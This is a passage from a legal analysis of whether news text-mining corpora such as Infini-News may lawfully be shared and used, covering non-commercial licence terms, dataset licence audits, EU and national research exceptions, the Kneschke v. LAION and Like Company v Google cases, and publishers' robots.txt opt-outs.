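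Courts have rarely had to interpret "non-commercial". In 2018 a US appeals court held that schools could pay FedEx to photocopy materials under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, even though FedEx made a profit. By the same reasoning, renting a cloud company's computers to train a model does not make a university's research commercial. In 2014 a German appeals court found the non-commercial condition too unclear to prohibit a public broadcaster from using a photograph on its website, and resolved the doubt against the photographer.

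Suppose a scientist at a software company uses a news corpus to study how reporting on inflation changed over ten years, and publishes the results and code. Under the Creative Commons definition, this is probably non-commercial unless the study is mainly a way to develop or advertise a product. It probably also meets Microsoft's terms, unless the company later puts the software from the study into something it sells. The Infini-News conditions are harder to satisfy. A company could call itself an institution, but the provider would have to decide whether work for an employer outside a university counts as academic.

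Mahari and colleagues recorded non-commercial terms on 352 of the datasets they audited and academic-only terms on 80. They combined the two for much of their analysis because the difference would rarely matter to developers, but it could decide whether this scientist's application succeeds.

**A university model is later sold.** A doctoral student trains a model on the corpus to recognise articles that merely repeat press releases. Two years later the university sells the model to a media-monitoring firm. The student downloaded the corpus and trained on it for research, so on a literal reading they kept the promise. The provider could reply that the sale exploits the corpus commercially, which the Infini-News datasheet forbids. That argument would be stronger if the university had planned the sale from the start. The buyer never accepted the conditions, so any contract claim would be against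 the student or possibly the university. To retrain the model on the corpus, the firm would need its own access, and that use would plainly be commercial.

A university could train a language model on the corpus for research and publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) under a licence that allows commercial use. If the university earns nothing, the release itself may meet the Creative Commons definition of non-commercial use. Companies could still build products on the model, which a provider who insisted on academic use presumably wanted to prevent.

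A provider that wants its non-commercial limit to cover models trained on its data has to say so, for example by requiring users to put the same limit on any model they release. The access conditions that Lazzaroni and colleagues describe set no terms for models that users train.

### Whether the restriction reaches the weights

As a contract term, a non-commercial restriction applies to a trained model only if the agreement covers models, and it binds only the person who agreed to it. Copyright could also bind anyone else who copies the model, but only if the weights contain a copy of protected material or count as an adaptation of it. Mahari and colleagues regarded this as unsettled in 2023. They noted that most dataset licences are based on licences for software or creative works, whose rules for "derivative" or "adapted" works do not clearly cover trained models.

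Two European rulings from November 2025 show that whether a model counts as a copy of its training data can depend on the model. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics, which they could repeat almost word for word. A model that had memorised news articles would be closer to the Munich case.

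Even on the Munich view, the newspapers would own the copyright in any articles contained in the model. The Graz researchers' restriction to academic use would not apply to the weights, because it was never part of that copyright. A newspaper could object to the model whether its use was commercial or academic, subject to any exception. A dataset provider might have a claim over what it added, such as language or country labels, but a model trained only on the article text need not contain them. With EB-NeRD, the publisher both set the restriction and owns the copyright, so it would have a copyright claim if the model reproduced its articles.

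### What happens to the label

In practice, a developer may never learn that a restriction existed. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers citing three image datasets. It found that researchers kept using copies of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after the datasets' creators withdrew them in 2019. The study also identified unclear licences as a problem, especially for models trained on datasets with non-commercial terms.

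The Data Provenance Initiative checked the licensing of 1,858 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning language models, against the papers and pages where their creators had set out the conditions. Hugging Face had no licence information for 69% of them, and 30% still had none after the annotators' manual search. In 27% of cases, Hugging Face's label was more permissive than the terms the annotators found, often because contributors had assumed the licence for the accompanying code also covered the data.

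The annotators found non-commercial or academic-only terms on 432 datasets. Hugging Face's labels showed either restriction for only 93 of these, suggested that commercial use was allowed for 122, and specified nothing for the other 217. These figures probably overstate the number of clear errors, because Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that those terms may not bind people who obtained the output from someone else, for the same reason that a gate's terms may not bind someone who receives a copied file.

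Later audits followed labels from datasets to models and then into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They searched GitHub for projects that used the more popular models and checked the code to confirm that it loaded them. Of the models trained on datasets with a non-commercial label, 20.7% kept that label. Of the projects that used non-commercial models, 6.7% kept it.

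Jewitt and colleagues also estimated that a project's licence conflicted with that of the model it used in 35.5% of cases. Under the rules in the European Commission's licence-checking tool, the figure was 3.2%, mainly because that tool lacks rules for the newer licences written for AI models. The loss of labels is a more reliable finding than the number of violations. The team also assumes that a non-commercial condition on data carries over to any model trained on it, which is legally unsettled.

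In a follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations survived in fewer than 7%. The wukong100m dataset prohibits commercial use and derivatives, but none of its 89 downstream models kept those terms.

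In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 96.5% did not include the licence text. The owner may still have given permission, since a clear label may be enough to show consent, but a user who wants to check the exact terms or who granted them often has nothing to consult.

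These audits measure labels and do not establish who broke the law. Their samples are also unrepresentative, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data and the researchers concentrated on popular ones. Counting chains gives extra weight to datasets with many descendants. None of the audits looked specifically at news corpora, though labels on news have no obvious reason to last longer.

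In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to add contracts or gated access rather than rely on labels alone. A publisher can do this when it releases its own dataset, but not when its articles are in a scraped corpus, because someone else chose the label and wrote the conditions. It can still enforce its copyright.

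## Whether research exceptions allow a news dataset to be shared

Publishers can enforce their copyright in scraped text unless the law allows the copying. For Infini-News, the University of Graz relies on research exceptions "recognised in most jurisdictions" and notes that comparable web corpora use the same access model. Common practice does not make sharing lawful, so the university's case depends on the exceptions. Nearly all of them let researchers copy works for their own analysis, but far fewer let researchers share the copies.

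### What the EU exception covers

Rosati (2025) points out in *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* that European exceptions permit specified acts for specified purposes. The main exception for research is Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It requires every member state to let research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums, copy works for text and data mining if the purpose is scientific research and they have lawful access to the works.

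A research organisation is a university, research institute or other body whose main aim is research. It must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to the results.

The University of Graz qualifies as a research organisation, and using software to label each article's language and topic fits the directive's description of automated analysis. Article 3 also lets the university keep the copies for further research and to verify results, provided it stores them securely.

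Article 3 of the 2019 directive covers only "reproductions and extractions" (extraction means taking contents out of a protected database). It creates no exception to the right of making available, which comes from a 2001 directive. According to the 2019 directive's preamble, joint research and peer review stay under an older exception for non-commercial teaching and research. That exception can cover making available, but each member state decides whether to adopt it and in what form. Directives generally work through national legislation, as UC Berkeley's *International and cross-border copyright* explains, so all member states must allow research copying, but their rules on sharing differ.

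The Graz researchers would probably fail if they argued that science depends on sharing and that courts should read the exceptions generously. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from a German newspaper group that had published confidential military reports. It held that press freedom could not justify uses beyond the exceptions listed in the 2001 directive, and the same reasoning would probably apply to academic freedom.

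Distributors might do better to argue that a gated release does not reach the public. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that emailing a protected work to a judge as evidence was not communication to the public, because it went to a closed group of officials. Three colleagues who share a folder are in a similar position. However, EU courts treat an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients as a public, and everyone in the world who could pass the Infini-News gate fits that description.

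### How national laws treat sharing

| Law | Who may copy, and for what | Who may receive the copies |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | Left to national law |
| Germany, section 60d | The same bodies, and individual researchers with non-commercial aims | A defined circle doing joint research, and individuals checking its quality |
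| Austria, section 42h | Anyone copying for a research or heritage institution, and individual non-commercial researchers | At most the same two groups as in Germany |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | Nobody, unless the copyright owner agrees |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone whose purpose is not to enjoy the work, including for data analysis | Anyone, for such a purpose, unless this unreasonably harms the owner |
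| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access, for computational data analysis, commercial or not | People verifying the results or collaborating on the research |

Under section 60d of Germany's Copyright Act, researchers with non-commercial aims may make their text and data mining copies available to a defined circle of people for joint scientific research. They may also give access to individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint work or the check is complete.

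The Graz researchers did their copying in Austria, so section 42h of the Austrian Copyright Act matters most to them. It implements Article 3 and has applied since 2022. The section gives them a sound basis for building the corpus, but it permits no more sharing than the German section does. Austrian courts do not appear to have applied it to a published dataset.

British law is the strictest of the six. Since 2014, section 29A has let researchers copy whole works for non-commercial analysis, but transferring such a copy to another person infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised the transfer. Read literally, the section bars two British universities working on the same project from exchanging a corpus that either could lawfully have built.

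Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for analysis, including commercial analysis and training software, and contracts cannot override this permission. But the person who made the copy may supply it only to verify the results of their own analysis or for collaborative research connected with it. They may not rely on this exception to supply the files to a stranger for an unrelated study, even an academic one.

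Japanese law comes closest to supporting the claim on the Infini-News card. Article 30-4 permits use of a work "in any way", to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. It lists data analysis as an example and is not limited to research bodies. A provider in Japan could therefore distribute a corpus to people who will only analyse it, and an academic-only condition would help show that this was the purpose. But media scholars often read a sample of articles closely, which looks more like ordinary reading. The article also excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Japanese government's usual example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, and news companies sell such databases.

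These six laws are not a representative sample. A broader review on Infojustice, a site run by American University's Program on Information Justice and Intellectual Property, classifies countries by whether their copyright exceptions are open enough for academic, non-commercial TDM, the use the Infini-News conditions specify. Some countries allow both copying and sharing, and a few are so restrictive that TDM is unlawful. Most are in between. They allow some copying, but whether they allow sharing is much less certain.

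Sean Fiil-Flynn, who co-wrote that review, and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 that outdated copyright laws hold back TDM research around the world. They were particularly concerned about international teams, which may be able to build a corpus lawfully in one country but not send it to partners in another. Most countries recognise some kind of research exception, but the evidence does not show that most of those exceptions permit a university to redistribute whole articles.

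### Whether a gate creates a defined circle

The strongest argument under European law for the Infini-News release is that its approved users form a defined circle of the kind German law describes. The gate does restrict access to those users, and the provider has a list of their names.

The group's size might not matter much. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar phrase in an earlier rule on teaching materials. A distance-learning university had put parts of a psychology book online for more than 4,000 enrolled students, and the court accepted that the rule could cover a group that large, though it limited how much of the book the university could use.

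However, those students were all enrolled on one degree course. Millions of people around the world have the institutional affiliation that Infini-News requires, and the provider cannot know in advance who will apply.

The requirement of joint research is a bigger obstacle. Section 60d covers entire works but requires the members of the circle they are shared with to do research together. Section 60c, another German provision, lets researchers share works with a defined circle for "their own" research, but only up to 15% of most works. One approved user of Infini-News might study election coverage in Brazil while another tests a classifier on Greek sports reports, without either working with the other or with the team in Graz. The Infini-News conditions on the card also set no end date for access, since there is no joint project to finish.

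The rule on quality checks would allow the files to be shared with a referee assessing the Infini-News paper, and probably with a team trying to replicate its results, but not with someone who wants to start a new study.

A provider could design gated access to fit the German rule by admitting the named members of a project, giving them the articles the project needs and ending their access when the project ends. This would work for a research consortium, but it would defeat much of the purpose of Infini-News, which is meant for researchers anywhere. The ungated search index holds the same articles, which also weakens any argument that only a closed circle has access.

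### Research corpora under fair use

The US statute lists research among the purposes that can qualify as fair use, and two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York offer the most support.

*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a library partnership's collection of more than ten million scanned books. Anyone could search the collection, but for books still in copyright the results showed only page numbers and the number of matches, unless the copyright owner had agreed to more. The court held that this was fair use because searching for words serves a different purpose from reading and does not replace the book. It also let the libraries give full texts to readers whose disabilities prevented them from using print, partly because publishers had done little to serve them. The court approved no other full-text access for readers, and most users of a news corpus could not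 claim access on the same grounds.

In its 2015 ruling on Google's book scanning, *Authors Guild v. Google*, the same court found that Google had acted lawfully in giving each partner library digital copies of the books that the library had supplied for scanning. The court reasoned that each library already owned the books, wanted the files for lawful uses and had agreed by contract to respect copyright. It would not assume that the libraries would break that agreement. A user of Infini-News makes similar promises, but receives articles from thousands of publishers whose work the user may never have bought.

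The court took a stricter view of a news archive in 2018. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the transcripts searchable. Subscribers could watch and download clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News did not challenge the search function, but it sued over the clips and won. The court held that TVEyes had deprived Fox of licence fees it could have charged for such a service.

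TVEyes had paying customers, so a university that gives its data away would have a better case under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. The effect on the market would be harder to defend. Publishers already license their archives, and Lazzaroni and colleagues present Infini-News as a free and larger alternative to Factiva. A publisher's lawyer would probably use that comparison against them. Lazzaroni and colleagues could answer that many of their users would never have paid for a subscription, and that Infini-News contains pages publishers left open to a crawler, whereas commercial archives include paywalled articles. No US court appears to have ruled on a university that distributes a full-text news corpus.

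### Kneschke v. LAION

In Europe, the leading case on research datasets concerns photographs. LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes LAION-5B, a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that developers have used to train image generators. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a reprint of a court press release, describes how LAION built it:

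1. LAION took the web addresses and descriptions of images from an existing American dataset.
2. It downloaded each image from the address given.
3. Software compared the image with its description, and LAION discarded pairs that did not match well enough.
4. For the remaining pairs, LAION published the web address, the description and other information about the image, but not the image itself.

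In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a picture by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop LAION from reproducing the photograph.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. LG Hamburg (2024) held that the download was a reproduction and that the exception for temporary copies did not cover it, because LAION had deliberately fetched the image to analyse it. But the research exception in section 60d applied. The judges accepted that compiling a dataset may not produce new knowledge by itself, but considered it enough that the work was a step towards later findings. LAION's purpose was also non-commercial. According to the headnote in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), creating a dataset to release it free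 of charge is non-commercial whatever use others make of it.

The judges did not need to decide whether the general TDM exception, which is open to companies, also applied. They doubted that it did, because the agency's terms probably counted as a valid opt-out. German law requires an opt-out for online works to be machine-readable, and the court was inclined to accept one written in ordinary sentences if software could understand it. It thought it would be contradictory to let developers build ever better language models under the exception but not expect them to use such models to read an opt-out.

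Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht (2025), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, announced that LAION could rely on both exceptions. For the general exception, it was enough that software had compared each image with its description, since whether the two match is itself information. The judges agreed that the agency's opt-out counted as Kneschke's own, because he had sold his pictures through it, but held that the opt-out was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the photograph.

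The opt-out was in ordinary English on the agency's usage page and in the site's source code. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the opt-out prohibited indexing, scraping and caching but did not mention text and data mining. Software would therefore have had to interpret the wording to recognise that it ruled out text and data mining, and the judges found that software could not do this in 2021.

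According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, a user generally has to show that no opt-out exists, but where there is one, the rights holder has to show that machines could read it at the time. Kneschke pointed out that ChatGPT can read such terms, but the court replied that tools like it were not widely established in 2021. The same wording on a website might therefore be a valid opt-out today. Kneschke also argued that a programmer could easily have written a detector in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The judges left open whether developers might have to write such software themselves.

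The appeal judges were even clearer than the lower court that LAION was doing research. They regarded filtering billions of pairs with new methods as applied research, and did not accept that LAION was merely preparing material for others. Kneschke argued that technology companies had too much influence over LAION. It had received computing power and a payment of $5,000 for access to data, and some of its members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI. The judges found that none of this amounted to decisive influence, and that donations and outside funding did not make LAION commercial.

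Exceptions must also pass the three-step test in EU law. They may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The court found that a dataset made for internal analysis did not compete with Kneschke's sales. It considered possible future competition from AI-generated pictures too abstract to rule out the exception at this stage.

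These findings would help the Graz researchers defend how they built Infini-News, if Austrian judges followed them. The university is more obviously a research organisation than LAION was, and labelling 1.36 billion articles by language and topic is at least as much an analysis as checking captions. The three-step test might be harder to satisfy, because the court's reasoning depended on LAION's internal use of the copies. A dataset that contains the articles could compete with the archives that publishers license.

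Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far the ruling extends to training. Bird & Bird reads it as confirming that the general exception covers generative AI, and the judges cited the EU's AI Act in support of that view. But according to the Federal Court of Justice's summary, the appeal court considered the later training irrelevant to the result. LAION was sued over one download, so the comments on training carry less weight than the decision on the dataset.

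The appeal judges let Kneschke take the case further because "the further development of the law requires a decision by the appellate court", as quoted in heise's *AI Training*. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report of the hearing, reports that presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case concerned only the creation of the dataset, not any later training.

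Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not carried out text and data mining (TDM), because TDM means analysing large quantities of data and LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The German statute favours LAION because it defines TDM as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. Kneschke would need to persuade the judges that the EU directive's definition is narrower, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that definitively.

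Koch said that the German court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that the judges were poised to refer questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research exceptions. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. This is less certain than the rest of the timetable, because the court's press release in May announced only the hearing and the judges had not set a date by the end of it.

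If the court refers the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, its decision will consist of questions, and the final judgment could take years. When Like Company's case against Google reached that court in 2025, Rosati expected a ruling in 2027. At a similar pace, the answers in the LAION case would arrive around the end of 2028. The European Commission is also reviewing the directive, so legislators could change the rules before the judges interpret them.

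### Links and full articles

Even a complete victory for LAION would not settle the main legal question about Infini-News, which is whether researchers may share the articles they copied. Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* describes the 2024 ruling as one about copies made to produce lists of web addresses. LAION copied the photographs, analysed them and published the addresses. The published dataset does not contain Kneschke's photograph, so he did not need to argue about LAION making it available. The Graz researchers copied and analysed news articles, then published the articles.

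In 2014 the Court of Justice considered a case brought by journalists against a Swedish company that gave its customers links to their newspaper articles. The court held that linking to articles freely available on the newspaper's own site needed no permission, because the links did not reach a new public. In 2018 it ruled that a German school needed a photographer's permission to post a pupil's presentation containing a photograph copied from a travel site, even though the photograph was free to view there.

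Part of the reasoning is that publishers lose control over copies. If a newspaper deletes an article, a link to it stops working, but a copy on someone else's server remains available. As a partial remedy, the University of Graz invites news outlets on the dataset card to ask for their site to be left out of future releases. This does not affect the current release or the copies that users have already downloaded.

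The researchers could produce a dataset much closer to LAION's from the files they already have. Each row of Infini-News contains the article's web address, the name of the Common Crawl file that holds the original page, and labels for language and topic. The publisher's wording is mainly in the columns for the text, the headline and the site's description of the page. Without those columns, the dataset would consist mostly of facts about the articles.

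Lists of identifiers are less reliable than shared text, as earlier attempts to rebuild news corpora showed. The Infini-News files include a safeguard that most such lists lack. Each row records the version of the extraction software used and a hash of the extracted text, which is a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does. Someone who fetched the page from Common Crawl and ran the same version could check whether they had recovered exactly the same article.

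The amount of work depends on the project. Few groups would have the resources to process Common Crawl's whole news archive again. A team that needed a few thousand articles would have to read through the archive files containing them, since the dataset's rows do not record where in each file an article begins. Each file is only about a gigabyte, so the job is manageable for a study of one event over a few days. Each team would then make its own copies and would need an exception in its own country to cover them.

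## Lawful access and publishers' opt-outs

A company that wants to train a commercial model on a news corpus usually cannot rely on the research exception. In the EU, its best defence is the general exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works for mining, even for profit. The company may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires but may not publish them.

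Article 4 has two conditions. The works must be "lawfully accessible", and the rights holder must not have reserved the right to mine them.

Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that lawful access includes access under an open access policy or a contract, such as a subscription, and access to content that is free to read online. The reservation, or opt-out, must be express and made "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in a form software can read. The usual form is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner names crawlers and lists the pages each should not fetch. It is only a request, so a crawler that ignores it still receives the page.

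Research organisations also need lawful access, but rights holders cannot opt out of the research exception, as Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) notes. If a publisher opts out, a university may therefore still mine an article that a software company must leave out.

Both conditions are easy to apply to someone who crawls a newspaper's site, because the crawler can check whether the page is open and read robots.txt. They are much harder to apply to someone who never visited the site and has only a file of scraped articles.

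### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has its first chance to interpret Article 4 for generative AI in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute. Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including a free, advertising-funded site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini's answer mentioned a 25-metre pool and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article.

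The publisher Like Company alleges that Google infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024 by training on its articles and through Gemini's answers. It relies on the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in the articles. Google replied that the answers reproduced nothing and that, if they did, the general text and data mining exception covered the copying (Bonadio 2026, in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*).

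Two of the Budapest court's four questions were whether training falls within the publisher's reproduction right and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to declare both inadmissible as hypothetical. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an online use, the only kind the press publishers' right covers. Proof that Google had trained on the dolphin article would therefore not have helped the publisher, which invoked only that right.

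Szpunar also discussed training, for completeness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers that the general TDM exception permits training on protected works as a rule. He based this on the exception's wording, context and purpose, and found that the three-step test did not require a different reading.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports what Szpunar wrote about the two conditions:

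- Developers may not collect text from manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and may not get around technical protection.
- Publishers can opt out through robots.txt, including through Google-Extended. This is a name that publishers put in robots.txt to tell Google not to train Gemini on their pages, which Google's ordinary search crawler may still visit.
- An opt-out in a site's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it.
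- To find out whether developers respect their opt-outs, publishers can consult the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of large models.

The summary offers limited help to a small portal because the European Commission's template asks most developers to name only the top tenth of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken.

The European Copyright Society, a group of independent copyright scholars, had urged the judges to be cautious. It thought the Hungarian court's questions confused chatbots with language models and search engines, and training with the answers a chatbot gives. It suggested that the judges concentrate on the answers, as Szpunar also advised. The Society also feared that a rash ruling could push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while authors' consent and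 pay remain unresolved.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. This matters for opt-outs because a publisher that opts out earns nothing unless a developer needs its text enough to pay for it.

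The judges are now deliberating. If they follow the opinion, they will not answer the training questions, and Szpunar's remarks on lawful access and opt-outs will remain one adviser's view. The German Federal Court of Justice may soon refer the LAION case to them, which would give them another chance to address these issues.

### Lawful access without a visit

If a company trains a classifier on a copy of Infini-News, whether it had lawful access to the articles could depend on how Common Crawl's crawler reached each page, whether the University of Graz was entitled to share the text, or what the company knew.

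One argument for looking at the crawler's access rests on the wording. The research exception covers works to which the researchers "have lawful access", while Article 4 covers "lawfully accessible works", a phrase that describes the work rather than the person copying it. On this reading, an article open to everyone on the web was lawfully accessible, and how a copy reached the company matters little. A practical argument is that the company could fetch the same text from the newspaper itself, so requiring it to do so would mostly add traffic to the newspaper's servers.

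However, the directive's preamble limits the exception to works "accessed lawfully by the beneficiary", which suggests that the person doing the mining must have lawful access. According to Euroconsumers' (2026) summary in a response to the European Commission, the Italian version covers works on networks or in databases to which access "has been lawfully obtained". A dataset on Hugging Face is probably a database in this sense, so an Italian judge might focus more on whether the company obtained the dataset lawfully than on the newspaper's site.

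The provider's right to share the articles therefore matters. In 2014 the Court of Justice held, in a Dutch case about levies on blank discs, that the exception for private copying does not cover copies from an unlawful source, because covering them would encourage the circulation of pirated works. If the same reasoning applies to Article 4, and the Graz researchers had no right to distribute the articles, every download of Infini-News is a copy from an unlawful source, and the company could not use even the articles that anyone can still read for free. The Court accepted a similar result in its 2018 ruling on the German school's use of a photograph.

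The company could answer that text mining differs from private copying. Someone who copies a pirated film gets it without paying, while someone who counts words in a free article does not deprive the newspaper of a sale. The legislators also set a separate condition for mining and did not mention the source of the copy.

A test based on knowledge would fall between these positions. Szpunar's phrase "manifestly illegal" would exclude only obviously illegal sources. German law already has a similar rule for private copies, which people may not make from an obviously unlawful source. Infini-News does not resemble a pirate library, since a university publishes it, documents how the dataset was made and offers to leave out publishers who object. Yet a company that reads the dataset card learns that the publishers still own the articles and that the university relies on research exceptions, which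 do not help the company.

Courts might also expect more from businesses. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that people who link to infringing copies for profit are presumed to know that the copies are infringing, while people with no profit motive are not. If the same presumption applied here, the company would have to check its source, though nobody could check 1.36 billion articles one by one. Any knowledge test has the drawback of favouring users who do not read the documentation.

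No court has decided which of these approaches applies to a downloaded dataset. The 2014 ruling is the most direct authority and favours publishers. Szpunar's more recent remarks are closer to the subject and favour users, but they are provisional and concern developers who gather text from the web.

A user who breaks the access gate's conditions may not have lawful access to the files. For example, if an employee falsely claims a university affiliation to get them, a court could easily find that the access was unlawful because it was obtained by deception. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee lawful access either, because the researchers cannot grant a right of access to articles they do not own.

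### Open, paywalled and deleted pages

The dolphin article is the easiest case because it could be read without a login or payment. Common Crawl and the company could both lawfully access a page like this. The company lacks lawful access to the copy in a dataset only if such access depends on the provider's right to share that copy.

On many newspaper sites with a paywall, the server sends the whole article, and a script in the reader's browser then hides the text from non-subscribers. A crawler that saves what the server sends, without running scripts, receives the complete article. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had collected large numbers of subscriber-only articles in this way. Common Crawl maintains that it does not go behind paywalls. Lazzaroni and colleagues write that Infini-News "inherently lacks paywalled content from premium outlets",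 but this is true only of paywalls that keep the text on the server.

Whether such an article was lawfully accessible depends on whether the script counts as a technical barrier. Users can argue that it stopped nothing, since the publisher sent the full text in response to a normal request. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that owners who want to restrict the embedding of their pictures on other sites must use effective technical measures, partly because users could not otherwise tell what the owner allowed. A publisher would reply that the script stops anyone reading with an ordinary browser, and that the crawler obtained the text only because it did not behave like one. Publishers that send the full text usually do so because search engines need it to index the page.

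The publisher has the better argument where the page is marked as not free. Google asks publishers with paywalls to add the label "isAccessibleForFree" to the structured data that search engines read. Anyone processing the archive could use that label to remove subscriber articles. Lazzaroni and colleagues already work out each site's country from publishers' addresses in the same kind of structured data. Downstream users cannot apply this filter to the finished corpus because it contains the extracted text but not the rest of the page.

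Suppose a newspaper published an article in 2019, Common Crawl copied it, and the newspaper removed it in 2022 after a complaint from someone named in it. Lazzaroni and colleagues present the permanence of their records as an advantage over fresh crawls, which run into dead links, and historians of the press will agree. But permanence also means that the text stays in circulation despite that person's complaint.

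Someone who copied the article for mining in 2021 may keep that copy for as long as the mining requires. A company that downloads it from the corpus in 2026 makes a new copy after the article has been taken offline. The company can argue that the lawful-access condition applies to how the text entered the corpus, when the page was open. But publishers would then be unable to withdraw anything a crawler had once reached, and the Court's ruling on the school photograph weighs against this reading. The company's case is therefore weaker for a deleted page than for one that is still open, even though the crawler treated both the same way. The law is no different for a page that disappeared by accident, perhaps because a local paper closed, but there may be nobody left to complain.

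### Opt-outs made after the crawl

Most publishers that now block AI crawlers began in 2023 or later, when Infini-News already had about seven years of articles. Whether their opt-outs apply to those older articles depends on which date a court uses.

If only the date of the crawl counts, publishers had no real chance to reserve their rights over much of the corpus, because the exception did not yet apply. The directive dates from April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law. Nearly five years of Infini-News predate that deadline.

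The alternative is to look at the date of each copy. Someone who copied an article for mining in 2022 could keep it despite an opt-out in 2023, but someone who downloaded the same article in 2026 would have to respect the opt-out. This fits the general rule that each act of copying counts separately under copyright law. The Hamburg appeal judges reasoned similarly when they asked whether machines could read the opt-out at the time LAION downloaded the photograph. But LAION downloaded the image itself, so the judges did not have to consider people who received a copy later.

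Developers object that this makes a dataset's legal status change from month to month. Two companies could train on identical files but have different legal positions because one downloaded them in July and the other in September. Training software also copies the stored files again each time it runs, and a publisher could argue that each run needs a new check for opt-outs. The European Copyright Society (2025) said the timing and location of opt-outs still needed clarifying. Szpunar's remarks, as Cornelißen reports them, do not address opt-outs made after the crawl.

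Judging each copy by the date it was made seems the better reading, because it protects people who relied on the rules at the time without giving everyone else a permanent right to copy old text. A company that adopts this reading needs to know what each publisher's robots.txt contained on the day the company itself downloaded the text.

### Text without its robots.txt

The corpus does not include publishers' opt-outs. A robots.txt file is part of a website and is never stored with the articles. Extracting the article text also removes the rest of the page, including any opt-out in its metadata or link to its terms of use.

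A user could argue that an opt-out has to be readable where the user encounters the work, and that a row of plain text without a warning contains no reservation. Publishers would answer that Article 4 requires them to reserve their rights in an appropriate manner, whether or not a particular user noticed. Their answer is stronger because the user can recover the opt-out. Each row of Infini-News includes the article's web address, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of many robots.txt files. Looking up 133,565 site addresses is a modest task for a company able to train a language model.

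It is unclear how a publisher's robots.txt file applies to a user who has no crawler, because a rule in the file may name only one crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a claim by Dutch news publishers against HowardsHome, a company that gathered and passed on news. The publishers' files excluded certain AI crawlers, including GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, but not HowardsHome's. The court found that this was not a valid opt-out against HowardsHome. On that reasoning, a company that downloads a corpus could argue that no publisher had named it. A publisher that excluded CCBot could reasonably reply that Common Crawl exists to supply text to others, so a rule against its crawler is hard to understand except as an objection to that supply.

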